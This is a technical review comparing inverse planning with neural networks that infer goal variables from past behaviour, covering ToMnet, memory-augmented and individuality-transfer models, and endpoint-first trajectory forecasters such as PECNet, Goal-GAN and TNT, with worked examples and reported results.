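# Goal Variables Inside Learned Predictors of Behaviour, Compared with Inverse Planning

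## How goals enter the prediction of behaviour

Researchers in cognitive science, robotics and machine learning use records of an agent's past actions to predict what it will do next, possibly in a place where nobody has watched it. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a robot. Inverse planning infers the agent's goal and then works out how the agent would pursue it. A direct behaviour model is a neural network trained to map situations to actions, with no designated goal. Networks with a goal variable fall between these two approaches. The goal variable is a designated quantity that the network infers from past behaviour and uses to generate its prediction.

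A claim about an agent's goal is informative to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do in situations not yet observed. Suppose a mouse has run to the same corner of a box ten times. The frequency of its past runs is enough to predict the eleventh. The claim that the mouse wants the cheese in that corner matters only when the cheese moves or somebody puts up a wall. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from the same idea, that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, an observer can make reasonable predictions about it in novel situations. The paper then proves that past behaviour only partly determines behaviour in a changed environment, even for an agent that chooses optimally by its own model of the world.

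Some researchers go further and use prediction to decide whether a system has goals at all. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews a measure that scores goal-directedness by how well an assumed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) predicts what the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that such a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This objection matters little if the aim is prediction, as long as the model also fits the system's behaviour in situations that weren't used to choose the goal.

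### States, policies and planners

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, for which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the standard definition. A state s describes everything that affects what happens next; in a maze, these are the positions of the agent, the walls and the objects. The environment dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) scores each action in each state, and a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the stroke number and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, the dynamics give the probabilities of where the ball lands, and every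 shot has a reward of −1.

A planner takes a reward function and the dynamics and returns a policy. A goal is a particularly simple reward function: each step costs something until the agent reaches the goal, and nothing after that. For a goal g the planner computes Q_g(s, a), the negative of the total cost that the agent should expect if it takes action a now and then carries on towards g. A perfect agent would always pick the action with the highest Q_g. Real agents take odd turns, so the planner usually returns a softened rule:

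π_g(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action.

This softened rule, often called the Boltzmann policy, is one of several possible modelling choices. Lazzati and Metelli list it alongside exact optimality and a variant that rewards the agent for acting randomly. In experiments on a puzzle with doors, keys and gems, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) found that assuming a planner that makes mistakes in its plans and actions matched people's goal inferences better than assuming the Boltzmann rule.

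### Three predictors side by side

Inverse planning runs the planner twice. To infer the goal, it asks how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate g and applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | past) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ π_g(aₜ | sₜ)

To predict, it runs the planner again in the new scene and averages over the goals that remain plausible:

P(a | s, past) = Σ_g π_g(a | s) P(g | past)

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) sets out a slightly more general form of this scheme. The observer sees positions rather than actions, so the likelihood of each move is a sum over the actions that could have produced it. The past may also consist of several episodes, each in its own environment, which the planner handles separately.

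In inverse planning, the modeller has to supply the candidate goals, the prior P(g), the costs, the dynamics and β. The list of goals limits these methods in practice. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out that Bayesian methods of this kind typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic candidates.

A direct behaviour model needs none of this. It learns

p(a | s, past)

from recorded behaviour, by adjusting a network until the actions to which it gives high probability are the ones that agents took. In robotics the simplest version is behaviour cloning, which drops even the past and copies a single expert's policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. Its contrast is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward function that made the turn worth taking.

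The goal-variable model has two learned parts. An encoder q(z | past) turns past behaviour into a distribution over the goal variable z, and a decoder p(a | s, z) turns z and the current scene into actions:

P(a | s, past) = ∫ p(a | s, z) q(z | past) dz

This model has the same form as inverse planning, with an encoder in place of Bayes' rule and a decoder in place of the planner, but it learns the likelihood from data. Examples include ToMnet, a network that summarises an agent's past episodes as a learned vector, and forecasters of human movement in which z, the encoder's output, is the position where the agent will end up. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), the encoder infers a goal from a trajectory in a single pass, and the decoder is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach whatever goal it receives. This use of an encoder is called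 amortised inference, because the computation needed to invert behaviour is done once, during training, and inference for each new agent then takes little computation.

The two approaches share this form but differ in two ways. First, inverse planning uses the same π_g to infer the goal and to predict behaviour, so inference and prediction cannot disagree about what a goal implies. In the learned model, the encoder and decoder are usually separate networks, and whether q(z | past) is the correct Bayesian inversion of p(a | s, z) depends on how the designers trained them. Second, in inverse planning g means "reach the cheese" because a person wrote it that way and the planner acts on it. In the learned model, z starts out as a list of numbers, and unless the designers supply goal labels or otherwise constrain z, training favours any content that helps predict the recorded actions.

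### Two objects on a line

A small example shows how the three differ. An agent stands at cell 0 of a line, with object A 3 cells to the left and object B 3 cells to the right. The agent can only step left or right, and each step has a reward of −1. A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and β = 1.

If the agent wants A, a step left costs 1 and leaves 2 more, so Q_A(0, left) = −3. A step right costs 1 and leaves 4 more, so Q_A(0, right) = −5. The softened rule gives

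π_A(left | 0) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88

and by symmetry an agent that wants B steps left with probability 0.12. One observed step left therefore gives P(A) = 0.88. The next step left is again e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under A as under B, so the odds rise to e⁴, about 55 to 1, and P(A) = 0.98. The inference leans heavily on β. At β = 0.5 a single step left would give only 0.73, and at β = 2 it would already give 0.98.

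(The values here are costs of the best route, the convention of Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, who take them from a standard search algorithm called A*. Baker and colleagues instead compute expected costs under the softened policy itself, so that the price of later slips enters Q. That would shift the figures somewhat.)

Now the agent returns to cell 0 and A and B swap sides. Inverse planning recomputes the policies for the new scene. An agent that wants A steps right with probability 0.88, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.12, so the forecast for a first step right is 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12 ≈ 0.87. A direct behaviour model that has learned "this agent goes left" forecasts a step left with high probability.

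Whether a network learns "goes left" or "goes to A" depends on its training data. If A was always on the left, both rules fit every recorded step equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The goal-variable model has the same ambiguity one stage earlier, because its z may store a direction or an object. Inverse planning avoids the ambiguity only because somebody defined the goal as object A. If the candidate goals had been "reach cell −3" and "reach cell +3", the planner would have predicted a move to the left after the swap too, with probability 0.87.

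Woodward ran this swap on infants in a classic 1998 experiment, described in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023). The infants watched a person reach for one of two objects, and the experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other object than when she reached to the new place for the original one. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have associated the reach with the object rather than its location.

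### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer here means prediction accuracy under a stated change from training. The four kinds below run from easiest to hardest for a learned predictor, and the table gives the part of each predictor that transfer depends on.

| Change from training | Inverse planning | Direct behaviour model | Goal-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | Posterior over goals | The network's use of the agent's past | Encoder |
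| New layout of a familiar kind | Planner, run on the new map | The network's reading of the scene | Decoder |
| Moved goal objects | The definition of the goal, then the planner | The whole network, which must have tied past actions to objects | Encoder (z must identify the object) and decoder (it must find the object) |
| New obstacles or dynamics | Planner, if it receives the new dynamics | No part designed for it | Decoder, which must have learned something close to planning |

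Predicting a new agent's behaviour in familiar scenes requires only a new estimate of that agent's goal. In the line example, a step to the right gives P(B) = 0.88, and predictions of the agent's later behaviour follow from that estimate. Inverse planning can fail even in this case if the agent's goal is not among the candidate goals.

A new layout of a familiar kind might put A five cells to the left and B two to the right. The planner's answer stays the same, because each step still shortens or lengthens the route by one cell. A decoder gives the same answer only if it was trained on enough lines.

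Behaviour is harder to predict when the goal object has been moved, because habit and goal now lead to different actions. A predictor that has confused the two will make errors in these cases.

A predictor with a perfect estimate of the goal can still fail when the obstacles or dynamics change. If A stays on the left but the "left" and "right" buttons are swapped, the estimate P(A) = 0.98 is as good as before. A planner that receives the new rule predicts that the agent will press "right" with probability 0.87, but a decoder trained only on the old wiring takes the correct z and predicts "left". The planner's prediction is correct only if the agent also knows about the rewiring. Lazzati and Metelli describe the same problem for robots that learn from an expert's demonstrations in a simulator and then work in the real world. Copying the expert's policy can fail there, while planning with the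 expert's reward function would reproduce the desired behaviour. However, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations and lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

In 2005, Baker and colleagues objected that a system that learns a separate policy for each goal can infer goals and predict actions within a static environment, but does not generalise to new environments where the policy must adapt. This is plainly true of a policy learned in one maze. A modern decoder takes the scene as an input and may have trained on thousands of mazes, so whether it generalises to new environments is an empirical question.

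### What the inverse-planning experiments tested

The 2005 paper is often remembered for predicting behaviour under changed constraints, as described in its abstract, but its evidence for this consists of simulations of infant studies. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had shown infants a coloured circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way. Infants looked longer when the circle kept to its old curved path than when it went straight, as if they had expected the efficient route. Infants who had watched the same curved jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths.

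Baker and colleagues gave their model slightly altered versions of these displays. After training with the obstacle, the model assigned the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one. Without the obstacle in training, the curved path was not an efficient route to the object, so the model inferred a more complex goal, reaching the object by way of a particular point, and gave the two test paths about equal probability. In a companion simulation, the model received three identical trajectories with and without an obstacle, and its preferred test path switched accordingly. The match with infants is qualitative, because looking times don't provide probabilities to compare with the model's.

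In the paper's one new experiment, sixteen adults watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese four times, from different starting places, in a box with a single internal wall that stayed in place. They then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting place. When all four runs were direct, the adults favoured the direct path throughout. When every run passed through the same unmarked point, their ratings shifted towards the path through that point with each run they saw, and the model reproduced this gradual shift. The model's ratings fitted the adults' ratings only after a rescaling with two free parameters, which is a small concession for a curve of this kind.

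In the 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues ran three larger experiments in grid mazes. In the first, 16 people judged, partway through a path, which of three marked goals the agent was heading for. The wall was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. The planner matters here because an agent that walks around the wall when it could have cut through the gap towards B probably doesn't want B, and people drew that conclusion. A model that allows goals to change along the way correlated with their judgements at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal and 0.96 for a simple heuristic based only on the latest move. The better models performed similarly on most trials, and the difference came from cases where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In the second experiment, another 16 people judged in hindsight what the agent had been after at an earlier point,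 and the changing-goal model again did best (0.95, against 0.91 for the heuristic and 0.57 for the fixed goal).

Only the third experiment tested prediction. Twenty-three people saw up to four example paths and then rated two possible paths from a new starting position. A model that allows one subgoal on the way correlated with their ratings at 0.96, and a version of the changing-goal model extended for the task correlated at 0.54. The fixed-goal model correlated at −0.03 because it always predicted the direct route, so the same planner failed to predict the ratings when it had the wrong set of candidate goals. The test changed the starting position but kept the environment and the goal, which is a milder change than a new layout.

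These studies tested the four kinds of transfer less fully than their formulas allow. Obstacles changed between observation and prediction only in the simulations of infant studies, and neither paper moved a goal object. The 2005 model could not have followed a moved object, because its simple goals are particular grid cells. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, the models were also given the cost function, the dynamics and the fact that the moving dot was an agent. Both papers compared their models with human judgements, so a correlation of 0.96 means that the model predicts what people expect the agent to do, which may not be what a real agent would do. The same limit applies to a more recent model by Ying and colleagues, which combines inverse planning with a weighing of costs. Its correlation of 0.83 is with how long players of a treasure-hunt game chose to watch another player before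 moving themselves.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) scores predictions against where the agent actually goes, though the agents are simulated. Each agent walks a near-shortest path to one of 24 destinations, and the predictor sees the start of the path plus earlier trips by the same agent. The learned model is trained on the simulator's true values to estimate the agent's preferences and its beliefs about which places are open. It predicts the destination from those estimates and the path so far. The inverse-planning baseline combines the agent's past visit frequencies with a Boltzmann likelihood. Because this likelihood closely matches how the simulator generates paths, the researchers treat the baseline as an approximate upper bound.

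With half the path visible, the learned model predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time for agents it had trained on and 36.1% for new agents. Inverse planning scored 34.8% and 40.4% respectively. With the whole path visible, inverse planning reached 93.1% on the familiar agents and the learned model only 55.6%, partly because its encoder averages over all steps, which reduces the weight of the last one. The learned model was about as accurate on new agents, at 56.9%. This is good evidence for the easiest of the four kinds of transfer, though the new agents differed from the old ones only in their preferences and walked the same map in the same way.

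## Summarising an agent's past behaviour as a learned vector

Inverse planning stores what it infers about an agent as probabilities over a list of goals that somebody wrote in advance. ToMnet has no such list. Its name is short for "theory of mind network", after the psychological term for the ability to attribute desires and beliefs to others. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) introduced it to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid mazes, and several later systems reuse its design.

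### The parts of ToMnet

ToMnet consists of three networks. The character net takes the agent's past episodes one at a time and turns each into a short vector f(τⱼ), where τⱼ is the sequence of states and actions in episode j. It then adds up the vectors:

e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

The result is the character embedding, a list of two or eight numbers that stands for this agent in every later episode. The order of the past episodes makes no difference to the sum, and an agent with no record gets the zero vector. Addition also suits the task. If episodes are independent given the goal, the logarithm of Bayes' rule is itself a sum,

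log P(g | past) = log P(g) + Σⱼ log P(τⱼ | g) + constant

so the character net could in principle learn to output evidence for each goal and leave the rest to the addition. Nothing in its training requires this particular solution.

The mental state net takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second, much larger embedding. This embedding has 32 numbers for each of the maze's 121 cells, so it can store information about particular places.

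The prediction net copies the character embedding onto every cell of the current map and combines it with the mental state embedding and the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the map, turns all this into predictions. It gives a probability for each next action and, for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. It also gives a map of expected state occupancy, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call the successor representation. For a recorded episode this is

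SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ I(sₜ₊ₖ = s)

where I is 1 if the agent is in cell s at step t + k and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the map sum to 1. With γ = 0.5 the map covers the next few steps, and with γ = 0.99 it covers the whole remaining route.

In ToMnet, the character net and the mental state net form the encoder, and the prediction net is the decoder. ToMnet predicts behaviour in a single pass, whereas inverse planning would search for a route.

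### Why training on many agents approximates Bayes' rule

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three networks together on a population of simulated agents. For each training example, they picked one agent and gave the networks some of its past episodes and a state from a new one. The networks received no labels for the agent's identity or goal. The loss for the next action was −log of the probability they assigned to the action the agent took, and the other two predictions had similar loss terms. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the networks learn how to learn about an agent from a few observations.

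The loss explains why the result resembles Bayesian inference. Write i for an agent and P(i) for how often it turns up in the training population. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the true conditional probability of the action,

q*(a | s, past) = Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) P(i | past)

because any other predictor has a higher average loss, by exactly its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q*. (The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative.) The formula for q* is the forecast that inverse planning makes, with agents in place of goals and the training population as the prior. A network with enough capacity and data therefore approaches the Bayesian forecast without ever writing down a posterior. The argument holds only on average over the agents and mazes in the training distribution. Outside it, the loss puts no pressure on the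 predictions at all.

The simplest experiment made this visible. The agents ignored their surroundings, and each had a fixed probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay). Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter α controls how varied an agent's behaviour is. At α = 0.01 an agent nearly always repeats one action, and at α = 3 it mixes them. After n past actions, n_a of which were action a, the exact Bayesian forecast is

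P(a | past) = (n_a + α) / (n + 5α)

One observed step to the left raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.96 if α = 0.01, but only to 0.25 if α = 3. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, with up to ten past steps per agent, and each network's forecasts approximated the exact probabilities.

Each network's error rose when it was tested on agents from the other populations. By the formula, a predictor that has learned α = 0.01 assigns a probability of 0.96 to a second step left by an agent for which the correct probability is 0.25. A network trained on a mixture of the two extremes learned to infer from an agent's past which population the agent came from, and adjusted its forecasts accordingly. ToMnet can thus handle new individuals of a familiar kind, and several familiar kinds at once, but it uses the wrong prior to forecast the behaviour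 of an unfamiliar kind of agent.

### Agents that want something

In the next experiments, the agents had goals and moved through mazes of 11 by 11 cells, each with up to four random walls and four different objects in random places. An agent earned a reward for consuming an object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. Nearly all of its possible reward came from one favourite object. The agents behaved optimally for their own rewards because they planned by value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best total reward available from every state by repeatedly updating each state's value from those of its neighbours.

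The objects changed places from maze to maze, so a rule such as "goes left" would have predicted badly in training. This variation prevented the ambiguity in the example of two objects on a line.

After a single past episode, ToMnet's predictions for a new maze qualitatively matched the agent's behaviour. In a harder version, the network received only isolated state-action pairs from the past, and its predictions improved as the number of pairs grew. With no past at all, it still predicted what any of these agents would do, such as moving away from corners. In one test maze, walls enclosed the agent in a chamber with an object that it didn't favour. ToMnet correctly predicted, as a planner would, that the agent would consume that object anyway, since this stops the penalties soonest.

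The character embedding in this experiment had only two numbers. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted them for 100 agents, the agents separated by favourite object, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action.

A fifth of the agents also received a penalty of 0.5 per move, so they mostly took whichever object was nearest. ToMnet saw one past episode of an agent's behaviour before making its prediction. If the agent had walked a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, its prediction favoured whichever object was nearest in the new maze, because the earlier choice was weak evidence of a preference.

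The researchers could have compared ToMnet with exact inverse planning, since they wrote the planner that produced the agents' behaviour. They didn't report that comparison, so the experiment shows that ToMnet learned to infer goals but not how much less accurate it was than exact inverse planning.

### Agents that are themselves neural networks

Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, have no planner that a modeller could copy. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three species of them to visit a subgoal and then consume a favourite object. Blind agents received only their own previous action and reward. Sighted agents without memory reacted directly to a 5-by-5 window around themselves. The third species had the window and a memory.

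The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each set combined three species, four favourite objects and ten networks per species, trained from different random starting weights. Each set contained only 30 distinct networks, because the researchers created the four preferences by swapping the object labels in the input of the same trained network. They also limited the variety by keeping only the best 20 of 33 training runs for each condition.

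For each agent, the character net received four full past episodes, and the mental state net received the current episode up to a random moment. The losses on the 120 held-out agents were as follows (lower is better).

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | State occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character net nor mental state net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
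| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with character embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

An action loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.48 for the action the agent took, compared with 0.33 for a loss of 1.12. The full network's action loss on the training agents was 0.72, so it predicted unfamiliar agents almost as well. The character embedding mattered most for predicting which object the agent would consume, as expected if it stores the agent's preference. The decoder depends heavily on this embedding. When ToMnet was given another agent's embedding (last row), it did worse than guessing evenly among the five actions, which gives a loss of 1.61.

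### Limiting what the embedding can hold

A two-number embedding trained poorly on these agents, and the eight-number embedding that worked had no structure that Rabinowitz and colleagues could make out. They then limited the amount of information the embedding could carry, with a method called the deep variational information bottleneck. The character net now outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of the eight numbers, and the prediction net receives a random draw from these distributions. The loss gains a penalty:

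β × Σ_d ½ (μ_d² + σ_d² − 1 − ln σ_d²)

The sum runs over the eight dimensions d. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every agent adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. Any dimension that varies with the agent increases the penalty, so training keeps that variation only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the increase. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01 and applied the same penalty to the mental state embedding.

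Four of the eight dimensions went unused. Of the other four, two distinguished the agents' species and two their favourite object. For blind agents, the favourite-object dimensions stayed at their default distribution, since a blind agent's path doesn't reveal what it prefers. The researchers could name the dimensions only because they already knew each agent's species and preference, and naming a dimension doesn't settle whether it amounts to a goal.

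Unexpectedly, the sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters. Comparing the predictions for the two showed that one kind explored the maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise. These are the left-hand and right-hand versions of the well-known wall-following method for getting through a maze, and each agent had learned one or the other during its own training. A modeller writing an inverse planner for these agents would probably not have included the distinction.

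The same method applied to agents with different fields of view separated the blind agents and those with 3-by-3 windows, but barely distinguished 7-by-7 from 9-by-9 windows. The embedding is inferred from behaviour, so it can only reflect differences in field of view that change how the agents behave.

### The false-belief test

Developmental psychologists use the Sally-Anne story to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the maze version, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the subgoal. When it stepped on the subgoal, the four objects sometimes swapped places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could see the swap only if it happened within two cells. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how likely the agent was to turn back to the object's old place. That likelihood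 dropped sharply when the swap was in view and stayed the same when it was not.

ToMnet received the whole maze, including swaps the agent missed, but it still predicted that agents would walk back to the old place after an unseen swap. Its boundary between seen and unseen swaps was softer than the real one, giving some weight to swaps too far away for the agent to notice. The pattern also held on a broader set of sampled mazes.

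More surprisingly, the result also held for a network whose training episodes had contained no swaps. The network could probably learn the pattern from ordinary episodes, because an agent with a small window never reacts to an object it hasn't come near. The network only needs to relate the agent's next move to what has appeared in the agent's window. This is an achievement for a predictor with no hand-written model of perception, but it doesn't show that the network represents beliefs. When the researchers added an output for where each agent believed the objects were, they had to train it on beliefs the agents reported, and they acknowledge that real-world observers rarely have such labels.

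### What kinds of transfer ToMnet demonstrated

The evidence covers new agents well, subject to the limited variety of the held-out set. It also covers new wall layouts and object positions, which changed with every maze. But all the mazes came from the same random generator, with the same size, kinds of walls, objects and five actions as in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced no new type of obstacle and no change in how actions work. The swaps come closest to new dynamics, and there the correct forecast was that the agent would carry on as if nothing had changed. The AGENT benchmark later tested a variant, ToMnet-G, on scenes unlike those it had trained on.

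Training on a distribution this wide takes many samples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relays an objection by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant learning this way would have to observe 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The 32 million figure matches the training schedule of 2 million batches of 16. Simulated samples are easy to generate, so this matters less for agents in a grid than for people, whose behaviour somebody has to record.

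Doering and colleagues trained destination predictors on far less data, 2,040 episodes from only 15 agents. One of their baselines, like ToMnet, turns an agent's earlier trips into unlabelled vectors and learns only from the destinations. They tested it on new agents whose mistaken beliefs about which places were closed followed patterns absent from training. With half the path visible, it was right 28.3% of the time, against 27.5% for a network that received no earlier trips. With the whole path visible, it did slightly worse than that network, at 41.5% against 43.8%. The earlier trips added almost nothing, possibly because 15 agents are too few for a network to learn how agents differ.

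Labels for preferences and beliefs barely improved accuracy when the decoder could still use the raw vectors (28.8% at half the path). When the decoder had to rely on the estimated preferences and beliefs instead, accuracy rose to 38.0%, close to the 39.8% of inverse planning. Most of this gain seems to come from the preferences, because removing the belief part changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in the standard tests. The constraint improved accuracy on a small dataset, but it requires labels that only a simulator can supply.

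### Memory instead of a single vector

A sum of vectors keeps a general impression of an agent but loses the details of particular moments. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ToMMY, which keeps the character embedding but also stores every step of the past episodes in a memory. Each entry has a key describing the situation at that step and a value holding the information to retrieve. To make a prediction, ToMMY selects the ten moments of the current episode most similar to the present state. It compares each one with all the keys and retrieves an average of the stored values, weighted by similarity. A second weighting then favours the most relevant of the ten.

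The agents in this study were scripted. They walked through a row of rooms, picked up a ball of their favourite colour in the first room, ignored the balls in the others and headed for a goal in the last. Only the agent's current room was lit, so the observer also had to remember where things had been. Nguyen and colleagues trained the models on three rooms and tested them on three and on five. ToMMY predicted the favourite colour better than their version of ToMnet in both tests, and the weights on its memory peaked around the moment in the past when the agent picked up its ball.

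The five-room test goes beyond the training layouts, but it mainly requires a longer memory, because the routes stay simple and nothing new blocks the way. Part of the improvement also came from training with extra examples of rare actions, since only models trained this way learned to predict when an agent would pick something up. ToMMY was also more accurate in a false-belief test that required the observer to recall where the keys lay at the start of the episode and which colour the agent needed.

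Other recent systems still use a single vector for each agent. *ToMCAT* (2025) represents each member of a team with an eight-number embedding and adds the observer's own profile to the inputs.

### Carrying a person from one task condition to another

Researchers cannot generate millions of episodes of human behaviour, and they often need to predict what a person will do in a situation where nobody has observed that person. In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* (eLife, 2026), Higashi trained an encoder to turn one person's choices in a source condition into two numbers. A decoder converts these numbers into the weights of a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and predicts the person's choices in a target condition. ToMnet instead feeds its embedding into a prediction network whose weights are the same for every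 agent.

In the first task, each round consisted of two or three choices between two options. Each choice led to one of two next states with probabilities that changed over time, and the round ended with or without a reward. Of 123 people recruited online, Higashi excluded 42 because their rewards, choices or response times fell outside set limits, which left 81. For each of these people, the model trained on the other 80 in both conditions. It then received the remaining person's choices in one condition and predicted that person's choices in the other.

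These predictions beat those of a standard learning model whose four parameters Higashi had fitted to the same person's choices in the source condition. When the individual networks performed the task, their total rewards correlated with those of the people they modelled (0.67 from three choices to two, and 0.59 from two to three). In a second task, 60 people identified noisy images of digits under easy or difficult conditions, with emphasis on speed or accuracy. The model again outperformed its baseline for all twelve pairs of source and target conditions.

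The baselines make the size of the gain hard to interpret. In the digit task, the baseline network had trained only on the person's own answers in the source condition. Higashi's model had also trained on 59 other people in the target condition, so it would have had an advantage even if the two numbers about the individual were useless. A journal reviewer asked Higashi for a version of the network without the individual information, which would separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of the extra training data, but the revision added the source-only baseline instead.

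Better evidence that the embedding matters comes from using one person's network to predict another person's behaviour. In both tasks, the predictions got worse as the distance between the two people's embeddings grew. Higashi suggests that the method works for new people because the training group contains others like them. The random-agent experiment showed that ToMnet depends on its training population in the same way.

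The change of condition is also smaller than it appears, because the decoder had already learned the target condition from other people and only the combination of person and condition was new. The reviewers objected that the conditions were variants of a single task, and Higashi dropped the claim of transfer across tasks. He expects transfer to fail between tasks that use entirely different cognitive functions. The embedding also has little to do with goals, since everyone in the first task sought the same reward. In simulated learners, its two numbers varied with the learning rate and with how consistently the learner chose the better option.

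*Low-dimensional latent spaces identify the functional structure of individual behavioral phenotypes*, a preprint on professional Counter-Strike 2 players, encodes each player's behaviour in several domains at once. It reports that the embeddings are stable across game environments and roles, that they improve predictions in new domains, and that two dimensions capture most of the variation in individual strategy. Here too, accuracy falls more in transfer when the embeddings are further apart. These results would go further than Higashi's if the training data contained no other players in the new domains, because the decoder could not then have learned the target condition from them.

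## Predicting the endpoint first and the path second

A character embedding needs earlier episodes of the same agent's behaviour. A self-driving car that comes across a pedestrian has only a few seconds of that person's movement, and it has to forecast the next few. Many forecasters built for this task use the endpoint as their goal variable. The endpoint is the position the agent actually occupies when the prediction window closes, for example 4.8 seconds from now. The network first predicts the endpoint e and then the path that leads there:

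p(path | past, scene) = Σₑ p(e | past, scene) × p(path | e, past, scene)

*TNT* (2020), by researchers at Waymo and Google, justifies predicting the endpoint first by separating two sources of uncertainty. A driver near a junction may turn left or right, which the researchers call intent uncertainty, and may take the chosen turn a little wider or faster, which they call control uncertainty. If the endpoint captures most of the intent uncertainty, a simple network can handle the control uncertainty.

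The equation holds for anything that moves, with or without intentions, because every path has exactly one last point. It splits the probability of a path into the probability of its endpoint and the probability of the rest of the path given that endpoint. This gives the designers a variable whose correct value is in every recording, whereas ToMnet was trained without correct values for its character embedding.

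### Three ways to build the two stages

Mangalam, Girase and colleagues (2020), in *It is not the Journey but the Destination*, built PECNet to forecast pedestrians seen from above. It receives 3.2 seconds of positions and predicts the next 4.8 seconds as 12 positions. The first stage is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn random numbers into plausible outputs for a given context. During training, the network encodes the past positions and the true endpoint and combines them into a mean μ and a spread σ. It draws a short vector z from that distribution, and a decoder turns z and the encoded past into an estimated endpoint ê. The loss has three terms:

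KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + ‖ê − e‖² + ‖predicted path − true path‖²

The first term pulls the distribution of z towards a standard distribution that doesn't depend on the true endpoint. At test time the endpoint is still in the future, so PECNet draws z from the standard distribution, and each new draw gives another possible endpoint.

The second stage combines the estimated endpoint with the past positions and estimated endpoints of nearby pedestrians, and outputs the other 11 positions in one pass. PECNet receives only positions, with no map or image, so a new wall can affect its predictions only through the way people move around it.

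Goal-GAN (Dendorfer, Ošep and Leal-Taixé, 2020), designed for the same task, does receive an image of the scene from above. A convolutional network combines the image with the encoded past and gives every cell of a grid a probability of being the final position. The loss for this map is −log pᵢ, where i is the cell in which the pedestrian ended up. Goal-GAN then draws one cell and passes it to a routing module, a recurrent network that produces the path step by step. At each step, the module receives its previous position, the remaining displacement to the chosen cell and the time, and it attends to the patch of image around the pedestrian so that it can react to obstacles. A second network is trained to tell generated paths from recorded ones, to make the generated paths more realistic. The routing module is closer to a planner than PECNet's second stage is, because it receives both a target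 and an image of its surroundings, but it doesn't search for a route.

TNT, designed mainly for cars, takes its candidate endpoints from a map. It samples points along the lane centrelines, at least one per metre, and a network gives each candidate eₙ a score f:

p(eₙ | past, scene) = exp f(eₙ, past, scene) / Σₘ exp f(eₘ, past, scene)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with a learned score in place of a planner's costs. The network also predicts a small offset for each candidate, since cars don't stop exactly on the sampled points. TNT keeps the 50 best of about 1,000 candidates, predicts one path to each, scores the complete paths, and selects six. Choosing candidates this way relies on vehicles never straying far from lanes. Pedestrians do stray, so for them the researchers use a grid around the person.

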